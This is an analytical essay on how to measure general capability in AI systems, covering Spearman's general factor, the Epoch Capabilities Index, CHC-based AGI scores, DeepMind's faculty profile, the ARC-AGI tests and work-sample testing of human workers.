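In *The Abilities of Man*, Spearman (1927) called the general factor g and argued that any test will measure it as well as any other "provided only that its correlation with g is equally high". On that condition, he wrote, even "the most ridiculous 'stunts'" would do. He named this the theorem of the indifference of the indicator.

In one of Spearman's studies, 114 children took eleven tests. After correction for measurement error, finding opposites correlated with g at 0.89, remembering a story at 0.79 and drawing inferences at 0.74, so very different tasks measured g nearly equally well. Some tests are still poor indicators of g. Spearman pointed out that right answers are mostly flukes on a test that is much too hard, and wrong answers are mostly slips on one that is much too easy. A saturated benchmark is a poor indicator for the same reason, whatever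 its subject.

Tests don't even have to be good indicators individually, if there are enough of them. Take two batteries with no tests in common, each with K tests, and suppose that every pair of tests correlates at r, within and across the batteries. The total scores on the two batteries then correlate at

Kr / (1 + (K − 1)r).

If individual tests correlate with one another at only 0.3 on average, two batteries of ten tests correlate at 0.81 and two batteries of forty at 0.94. This is because what is specific to each test tends to cancel out as the number of tests grows, while what they share adds up.

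In 2004, Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues tested whether different test batteries yield the same general factor. They gave one group of people three separately built batteries, and the general factors extracted from each correlated completely. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the analysis with five batteries and 500 Dutch seamen. These batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity and few that relied on language. The seamen were close in age and somewhat restricted in their range of ability, which usually lowers correlations. Even so, the general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. That test has only four tasks, all similar pattern puzzles.

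This is the best evidence for the view, and the Cattell result makes it more convincing. A battery of near-identical tasks measures the particular skill those tasks require as well as g, just as Spearman's Latin marks did. So the evidence supports treating varied sets of tests as interchangeable, but it doesn't support using a set that lacks variety.

Spearman also wrote that the tests of his day had barely touched self-awareness or the understanding of other people's thoughts and feelings. AI benchmarks today have much the same gap. Spearman had one study of how people understand others, and he called the evidence "deplorably meagre". In that study, a test of "psychological" problems correlated with g at 0.67, in the middle of the five tests used.

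### The same pattern in AI models

AI models also show a positive manifold. Epoch AI ranked models on each benchmark in its collection and compared the rankings, using only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with every other benchmark. It reports a median correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, though elsewhere it gives the number of benchmarks as 15. It sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other". The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones, a surprisingly small difference. If all 17 benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.73, the first principal component would explain about 75% of the variance.

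These figures strongly support the view that the choice of tasks is unimportant. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.73, the battery formula implies that two non-overlapping suites of five benchmarks each would correlate at 0.93. Even the total scores on ten mathematics benchmarks and ten coding benchmarks would correlate at about 0.84, if pairs within a subject correlate at 0.79 and pairs across subjects at 0.68.

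Some of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Epoch AI gives the example of results that range from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), two models that almost any test would rank in the same order. The correlations are therefore good evidence that models have improved at many things together, but weaker evidence that a mathematics score can show which of two models released in the same month is more capable.

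Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, ran a factor analysis on Artificial Analysis data covering 156 models and ten benchmarks. To decide how many factors to keep, they used parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those random numbers would produce. Only one factor met this test, and it explained 75% of the variance. The benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions. Benchmarks of programming, following instructions and reading long documents fell in between.

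They see this as a problem because they think it shows that the field has built many benchmarks that measure the same thing. They built a new one from three tests that psychologists use on people: pattern puzzles, a search for hidden tokens, and a card-sorting game whose rule changes without warning. The average score on these tests correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. This gives Spearman's view some support, but the comparison covered only ten models, and the picture version of the pattern puzzles barely correlated with the standard average (0.09).

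Burnell and colleagues found more than one common factor in an earlier analysis of language models, published in 2023, and Ilić and Gignac studied how the models' abilities are related in a 2024 paper. The title of the 2024 paper asks whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or "achievement", meaning roughly what a pupil has been taught. The question is reasonable because the models are trained on much of the internet.

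### Item response theory

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the one-factor idea by combining each AI model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. The mathematics comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Anthropic has its own version of the index.

The theory places people and questions on one scale. In a common version, the probability that someone with ability θ answers a question correctly is

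P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here b is the question's difficulty, c is the chance of guessing right, and a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates people whose ability is just below b from people whose ability is just above it. If c is 0 and a is 1, someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone one unit more able has a 73% chance. If a is 3 instead, the more able person's chance rises to 95%. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) applied this model to AI systems, where a "question" can be a whole video game.

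The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives every question the same discrimination. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) proves that under this model all pairs of questions must correlate positively, and uses this result to find faulty questions. A question that strong models fail and weak models pass, for example, may well have a wrong answer key. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but a benchmark builder who deleted every question that correlated negatively with the others would guarantee a positive manifold.

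Item response theory also assumes that, once a model's ability is known, its success on one question doesn't help predict its success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) warns that this assumption can be a problem for some AI benchmarks. For example, five questions about the same passage break it, because a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong.

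### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Results for individual questions are often unavailable, so the index treats each benchmark as if it were one question with a percentage score. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation for the expected score of model m on benchmark b:

performance(m, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b))).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. C_m is the only term that describes the model, so the equation cannot represent a model that is good at code and bad at pictures. A steep slope means that scores change quickly as capability rises near the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

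The difficult part is comparing models that never took the same test. For example, an old benchmark P and a new benchmark Q might both have a slope of 0.1. Model X has taken only P and model Z has taken only Q. Each scores 50%, so each model's capability equals the difficulty of the benchmark it took. Model Y has taken both. It scores 88% on P, which puts it 20 points above P, and 27% on Q, which puts it 10 points below Q. So Q is 30 points harder than P, and Z is 30 points more capable than X.

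The actual calculation estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The original version, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It chose the values that minimized the squared prediction errors, with a mild penalty on extreme values. The current version uses Bayesian statistics, which gives a range of plausible values for each number as well as a best estimate. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because a score near 0% or 100% provides little information about how capable the model is.

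Joining P and Q this way assumes that capability is one thing. If Y had been trained especially well on Q's subject and scored 50% on it, Q would look only 20 points harder than P, and Z would lose 10 points even though Z itself hadn't changed. With many shared models, these distortions partly cancel out, unless most of the models have the same speciality.

The data don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of a point. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places everything else relative to these two. A score of 140 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, a model that scores 10 points higher than another has about 2.7 times the odds of success, wherever the two are on the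 scale.

Before fitting, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing and known errors. On a test with four options per question, 25% counts as 0 and 62.5% counts as 50%. In the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 43% of the lower-tier items had errors, so a perfect model's expected score was only 57%, which counts as 100%. When a model has scores from several settings, the index uses the best one.

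According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index now draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Epoch AI runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, including GPQA Diamond, MirrorCode, chess puzzles and the board game EBR-bench. Another 32 come from outside leaderboards, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, GeoBench (which asks where a photograph was taken), a test of story writing, and OpenAI's GDPval. The remaining 14, mostly older tests such as MMLU and GSM8K, come from developers' own reports. Many of the benchmarks test mathematics or code, but the set covers a broader range than the handful usually included in a model announcement.

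Ho and colleagues don't assign the weights in their index by hand, as Artificial Analysis does, but the choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. They admit that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. So if the field produces ten coding benchmarks for every social one, the index shifts towards coding. Someone who believes in a single factor needn't worry about this, since coding would then be as good an indicator as any.

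### How well one number predicts

Hardly anyone in AI holds Spearman's view in its pure form. Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture a model's capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity. They then checked how much this simplification missed. Their statistical model's predictions accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The researchers had used these same scores to fit the statistical model, so its predictions for new benchmarks would probably be worse.

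Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* already replaces the single ability with four. But Spearman expected a few specialities on top of a strong common factor, so finding them doesn't refute him.

### From a mathematics score to other abilities

People who accept the general factor infer that a mathematics or coding score is fair evidence about untested abilities. The loadings from the 156 models show roughly how strong that evidence is. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, has a loading of 0.870, and Tau-Bench, which tests models as conversational agents, has a loading of 0.818. By Spearman's product rule, the two should correlate at 0.71, so a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics should be about 0.7 standard deviations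 above average as an agent. The mathematics score is therefore useful evidence, but about half of the variation in agent scores would be unrelated to it.

The inference assumes that the models being compared differ in general capability about as much as the 156 did. If they are only half as spread out, and the variation specific to each benchmark stays the same, the expected correlation falls from 0.71 to 0.38. A buyer choosing among this month's three best models is comparing models with a similarly narrow spread, so the choice of tasks matters much more to that buyer than to a historian of AI.

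The indicator must also remain a good measure of the general factor after training. A child who has practised one kind of puzzle for a year will do well on it without becoming much cleverer, so the puzzle no longer measures that child's general ability well. Epoch AI says its own index has a similar problem, because developers can optimize for particular benchmarks and make their models look more capable than they are. Mathematics and code are most exposed to this problem, since their answer keys can also be used as training signals.

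The untested ability also has to belong to the positive manifold. Spearman required a test to correlate with g, and we can't know whether comforting a patient does until someone measures it in a fair number of models. Spearman also didn't think g was enough for every purpose. He hoped to end the old complaint that you can't judge a man's ability to command troops from his marks in Greek syntax. He planned to do this by measuring how well each examination captured general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence mattered for the post compared with honesty, zeal, health and special skills.

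Even a perfect correlation would establish only how the models rank. Suppose a model has an index score of 155 and its success rate on nursing tasks follows the index equation exactly, with a slope of 0.1. The model would succeed at 82% of the tasks if the difficulty of nursing is 140, but at only 18% if it is 170. The model that is best at mathematics would also be best at nursing in both cases, but a hospital could use it only in the first. Someone has to test models on nursing to find out which case is true.

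## The view that tests should cover human mental abilities or measure learning itself

A theory of intelligence might help narrow down what to test if nobody can test a model on every activity. Some researchers want a test for each of the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people. The AI researcher François Chollet wants to measure how efficiently a system learns something unfamiliar, because he thinks no list of skills captures intelligence.

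### How psychologists chose their tasks

In 1904 the French government set up a commission on children who were failing in ordinary schools. The psychologist Alfred Binet and the doctor Théodore Simon wanted a reliable way to find those who needed special teaching. Their 1905 scale had 30 short tasks, such as repeating digits and explaining how a fly differs from a butterfly. With no agreed list of mental abilities to sample from, they looked for practical tasks that depended little on schooling and that older children passed more often than younger ones. In 1908 they sorted the tasks by the age at which most children passed them. A typical five-year-old, for instance, could copy a square and count four coins. Binet later wrote that it hardly mattered what the tests were, so long as there were many of them.

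David Wechsler, who tested American recruits during the First World War, met men who did badly on intelligence tests but had managed well in civilian life. Many of the tasks relied on language, which put immigrants and people with little schooling at a disadvantage. In 1939, as chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, he published a scale in which about half the score came from "performance" tests, such as copying patterns with coloured blocks, arranging pictures into a story, or spotting what was missing from a drawing.

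Louis Thurstone at the University of Chicago gave more than 50 tests to 240 students. In 1938 he reported that a handful of separate abilities could explain the correlations between their scores, among them verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualization, memory and perceptual speed. Spearman had explained similar correlations with one general factor. The same table of correlations fits more than one set of factors, so the data alone can't settle which explanation is right. Thurstone preferred solutions in which each test depends on only a few factors. When he later tested schoolchildren, he found that his separate abilities correlated with one another, so there could still be a general factor above them.

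The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC, combines two accounts of human mental abilities. In the first, Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which they have learned, and John Horn added further broad abilities. John Carroll developed the second by reanalysing more than 460 sets of test results. In 1993 he proposed three layers, with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major IQ tests now follow the combined model, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). A great deal of data supports the model, but Carroll could find only abilities that people had already thought to test.

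The 1937 revision of the Stanford-Binet, the American version of Binet's scale, shows how much a test's builders can decide. Lewis Terman and Maud Merrill dropped a few trial tests with the largest differences between boys and girls because they considered them probably unfair. They kept a mix of others on which the sexes differed, so that the differences largely cancelled out. For example, if boys pass 60% of the items about blocks and 50% of the items about words, and girls do the reverse, a battery with ten of each gives both groups an average of 11 points. With twenty block items and ten word items, boys average 17 and girls 16. The nearly equal averages on the finished scale were therefore partly the result of design decisions, and couldn't be used as evidence that boys and girls are equally intelligent.

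Terman and Merrill did not balance out the gap between the children of professionals and the children of labourers in the same way. They had to decide which differences between children were real and which came from faults in the test. Anyone who builds a test to compare people with machines faces the same kind of decision.

### Ten abilities at 10% each

*AI Evaluation* (2014) linked the CHC model to machines by pointing out that the topics in an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception, roughly match some of the model's abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) turned the model into a scoring system. Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU and MATH, wrote it with 32 others, including Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped create the CHC model. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that at least matches the "cognitive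 versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives ten abilities 10 points each, so a system with 100 points would be an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
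| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around flights and a friend's dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after it has been rotated | 0 | 4 |
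| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk; compare two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out text as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability has smaller parts with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and understanding what other people know, and 1 each for planning and adaptation. One test of adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 got half the points for induction and none for adaptation.

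Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can then judge by hand whether a model can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. This has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks because developers can't train for known questions, but two graders may give the same model different totals. GPT-5, a 2025 model, scored 57%, but OpenAI has since replaced it several times, so that score is a poor guide to today's best models.

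The profile supports the complaint that the usual benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. GPT-5 earned 29 of 30 points on the three abilities closest to school subjects (knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics) but 28 of 70 on the other seven, so a test of school subjects alone would have made its general ability look nearly complete.

The same figures show how much the total depends on the weights. If w is the share of the total that goes to the three school subjects, GPT-5's score is about

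97w + 40(1 − w).

If all ten abilities are weighted equally, the school subjects count for 30% of the total score, which is 57%. The total would rise to 68% if the school subjects counted for 50%, and fall to 46% if they counted for 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to favour breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives Hendrycks and colleagues some credit for taking their list of abilities from psychology, which kept them from making up one that suited them. But they still chose the weights, the rule for adding up the points and the way of adapting human tests. They also had some freedom with the list. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in one version of the CHC model, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or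 sensory ones. That version also treats storing and retrieving long-term memories as one ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same and given nine abilities equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%. The split takes four points off the total, but it isn't eccentric, since McGrew's own later version of the model also separates the two.

Adding up the points also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage at all and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten scores as well as the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead compares totals under different rules for combining the scores. If x₁ to x₁₀ are the scores as fractions of 1, a general formula for an average is

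M = ((x₁^p + … + x₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. A lower p gives weak abilities more influence on the score. At p = 0.5, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 49% and GPT-4's from 27% to 15%. As p approaches 0, both scores fall to zero because each model has at least one ability with no points. The right value of p depends on how much strengths can make up for weaknesses in the tasks the system has to do, which can't be determined from research on human intelligence.

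### Whether a map of human abilities fits machines

Psychologists found the abilities in the CHC model by studying how people differ. They count memory and vocabulary as separate abilities because some people are good at one and poor at the other. Language models may differ from one another in quite different ways. Haznitrama and colleagues needed only one factor to describe the models, though the benchmarks in that analysis covered a much narrower range than an IQ test.

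A familiar task may also measure something different in a machine. When a psychologist reads out eight digits and a person repeats them, the person has to hold them in mind. A language model that receives the digits as text still has them in its input when it answers, so it can copy them. Success is therefore much weaker evidence of a good short-term memory in the model than in the person.

People who favour this approach can reply that they use the list as an inventory of what people can do, which doesn't require machines to have human minds. If a system can't remember yesterday's conversation, it lacks something that nearly every adult has, whatever its internal structure. The list is useful as an inventory, but the CHC model's statistical support doesn't carry over to that use. That support comes from a century of factor analysis, which is good evidence about how abilities group together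 in people but doesn't show that ten scores are the right summary of a machine.

Hendrycks and colleagues care how a system gets its results. They call some strengths "capability contortions" because they hide a weakness. For example, a model that accepts very long inputs can reread a whole project each time it works on it, without having stored anything from the day before. They consider this inefficient and think it will fail on jobs that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also use diaries and files to make up for limited memory, and an employer may not mind whether an assistant remembers an instruction or looks it up.

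### DeepMind's profile

Researchers at Google DeepMind kept the idea of ten abilities but dropped the total. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, draw on neuroscience and cognitive psychology as well as on intelligence testing. Eight of their "faculties" are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
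- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowing and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two faculties in DeepMind's list, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. This makes social cognition as prominent as reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, give 2 points out of 100 to understanding what others know, and divide other social skills between knowledge and vision. DeepMind's researchers leave speed off their list because it depends partly on hardware, but they want to measure it on every task.

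They propose to test each faculty with several kinds of task. The tasks should be private, so that no model has seen them in training, and an outside body should check both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). For each faculty, the researchers would report what share of those people the system beats.

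This fixes a weakness of the 57% score, which was not based on a comparable sample of people. A statement such as "better than 70% of adults at planning" is also easier to understand than a score of 7 out of 10.

A system above the human median on all ten faculties would have to be more versatile than most adults, whereas Burnell and colleagues say it would match at least half of the sample. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all ten. If every pair correlated at 0.5 and the scores followed a normal distribution, one person in eleven would be. A system could therefore score below the median on one or two faculties and still be as well-rounded as a typical person.

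Researchers using the profile don't have to decide how much each faculty should count, at least until someone has to choose between two systems with different strengths. They still have to combine the tasks within each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave the method open. They also accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines and that machines may have others that people lack, so they classify what a system can do rather than how it does it.

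That choice leads them to test whole systems, including any tools that come with the model. But if a system can search the web during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures how well it searches. Their solution is to give the people in the comparison the same tools. This makes the comparison fair, but the test may no longer measure memory.

So far the framework is mostly a plan, and the three profiles in the paper describe imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a $200,000 competition for tests of the five of the ten faculties that they thought most lacked good tests (learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition). Burnell and colleagues also say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to performance in real work, which is the criterion evidence an employer would ask for.

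### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet set out his alternative in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which argues that a high score on any fixed task shows little about intelligence. A developer can raise a system's skill by building in the necessary knowledge, as the programmers of early chess computers did, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 played the equivalent of 45,000 years before it beat the world champions in 2019. A person who reached the same level in a few thousand hours would have learned far more from each hour.

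Chollet therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency across a range of tasks, taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the test was from that experience. For one task, the core of his formula is

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience).

He expressed these as amounts of information, relative to the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Generalization difficulty is the share of that program that a system can't get from the simplest solution to its training examples. Priors are the share it already has at the start, and experience is the relevant information it takes in as it learns. Suppose two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.9. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the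 first a score of 0.6/0.3, or 2, and the second 0.6/1.0, or 0.6. The full definition averages over many tasks.

Nobody can calculate this for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet used the definition as a guide to what a good test should control.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary on Chollet's work, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. This doubt matters more for "capability" than for "intelligence". For example, a patient would rather see an experienced surgeon than a brilliant student who learns twice as fast. Chollet's measure is most useful for predicting performance when the work changes and nobody has relevant experience.

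### From coloured grids to games without instructions

The first test built on these ideas was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by a rule, such as "fill in every closed shape". The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving the puzzle requires only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist, simple geometry and counting. In principle, this keeps priors and experience roughly equal for everyone.

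A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written rules. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5%, largely by training the model further on each puzzle's examples. Ordinary language models had done badly on the puzzles throughout, while their scores on exam-style benchmarks rose quickly. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, then made rapid progress. This counts in the test's favour, because scores stayed low through years of improvement by scale alone and rose with a new method that also turned out to be valuable for programming.

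ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the same format but used harder rules, often several in one puzzle. People needed about five minutes per puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by pressing keys or clicking cells and seeing what changes. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions.

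The score depends on how many actions the player takes. If a good human player needs h actions for a level and the AI system needs a, the system gets roughly

(h/a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure comes from the middle of the people who completed the level, such as the third best of five. Levels count in proportion to their number, so in a game with five levels the last is worth five times as much as the first.

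Because of the squaring, a system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human player scores 25%. A system that plays the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores higher, at (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system failed to work out the game.

The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that some untrained people can solve each one, though a randomly chosen person wouldn't complete them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished all its levels. For many games, six or more did.

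### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.5%. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The Decoder reported that by the end of July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 38.3% with settings OpenAI chose. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

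In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports the results that the foundation published on December 4. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. On ARC-AGI-2, four contest teams passed 85% on the hidden puzzles, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. People can no longer cite these tests as evidence that AI can't handle unfamiliar problems.

The results depend heavily on the software around the model, known as a harness. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's set-up also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a set-up of that kind but 70.3% with the standard harness, with which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much those two features helped an earlier model.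 Chollet said different settings for different companies were acceptable if everyone reported the settings and the cost.

OpenAI has a reasonable case, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. But whether OpenAI is right depends on whether the score is meant to measure a model or a whole system, the same question Burnell and colleagues faced with search tools. The ARC Prize Foundation has also changed its position, since its ARC-AGI-3 paper had said that official scores would use no harness at all.

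Training is a more serious problem for Chollet's argument. A developer can have a model invent millions of new ARC puzzles and then train it on its correct solutions. The test puzzles are then familiar to the model, even if it has never seen those exact ones. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used ARC's colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

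In 2026, a model trained from scratch with only 76 million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than the previous year's winning score, though the two scores come from different sets of puzzles. A model this small is unlikely to have much general intelligence, so a specialized model must be able to do fairly well on these puzzles.

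Other strong entries started from general models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which an open language model writes programs, tests its guesses about a game and keeps files of confirmed rules. It scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Nobody trained it on the test games, but one chosen entry for each contest used further training on attempts by earlier versions of the system. Frieder credits the results to many small design choices rather than any single method.

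ARC-AGI-3 is harder to train for. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private ones are more difficult and mostly use different mechanics. Special preparation also carried over poorly between games when the foundation tested it. A harness that researchers had developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The near-perfect scores of late 2026 are therefore good evidence that the best models can quickly learn new games of this kind.

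ARC-AGI-3 scores are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's sense. His formula divides by all the relevant knowledge a system already had, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions within the game. A model that had practised on a million similar games would get the same score for the same actions as one that had never seen any. The foundation tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of a company's private model.

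Counting actions also favours machines in one respect, because a model can compute for any length of time between moves. GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games in that test set. The designers meant each game to take a person no more than about 20 minutes, so the human players were still far more efficient in terms of money. Costs also vary greatly between AI systems, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed by a factor of more than a thousand.

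Like Terman and Merrill, the foundation decides which differences the test will show. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), it said it aimed to find tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Such tasks are good for finding out what machines still lack, but they can't show how far machines are behind people overall, because the designers leave out tasks that machines already do well. The foundation says that it measures a remaining gap and replaces the test when the gap closes. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether systems can invent new ideas.

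All three tests use small coloured grids with exact rules and a clear right answer or win condition. A person who learns such games quickly will probably also learn a new card game or a new job quickly, because these abilities correlate in people. Researchers need to test whether they also correlate in AI systems, and Epoch AI's discouraging results on EBR-bench are a reason to doubt that they do.

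## The view that tests should sample the work people do

Some AI researchers would call a system generally capable if it could do most kinds of work that people do, and they build tests out of that work. They don't need to know how games, puzzles and memory are related, just as an employer who can watch applicants do the job doesn't need to.

Governments already keep lists of work, so supporters of this approach can answer the complaint that nobody can list what a general system should be able to do. The US Department of Labor's database, O\*NET, had 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks when Wang, Shao and colleagues used it for *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). A test maker can draw a sample from such a list, and anyone can check what the sample leaves out. The approach also doesn't assume that machines have the same set of abilities as people. A law firm whose AI system drafts sound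 contracts doesn't need to settle whether the system reasons. And work includes much that exams don't, such as finding the right file or making a report look professional.

### What employers learned from work samples

Before building a work-sample test, a psychologist does a job analysis, which involves watching and interviewing people who do the job, listing their tasks, and asking how often they do each one and how much it matters. Applicants then do some of the important tasks while an examiner scores their work. In 1972 the psychologist James Campion had maintenance mechanics install pulleys and belts, repair a gearbox, align a motor and fit a metal sleeve to a shaft. The correlations between their scores and their supervisors' ratings ranged from 0.42 to 0.66, while written tests, including one of mechanical comprehension, hardly predicted the ratings. He tested only 34 mechanics, so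 these figures are rough.

In 1984 John and Ronda Hunter pooled many such studies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between work samples and job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter repeated that figure in an influential 1998 review, where it was the highest for any selection method, just ahead of general mental ability tests at 0.51. But in 2005 Philip Roth and two colleagues collected more studies and found an average of only 0.33, even after correcting for errors in the performance ratings.

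In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues revised the estimates of how well most selection methods predict job performance. Employers can measure performance only for the people they hire, who tend to have similar, high scores, and this lowers the correlation between scores and performance. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had overcorrected for this. Their estimates of the correlation were 0.33 for work samples and 0.31 for mental ability tests, so each accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in performance. The research on people therefore no longer shows that a work sample predicts performance much better than a general test.

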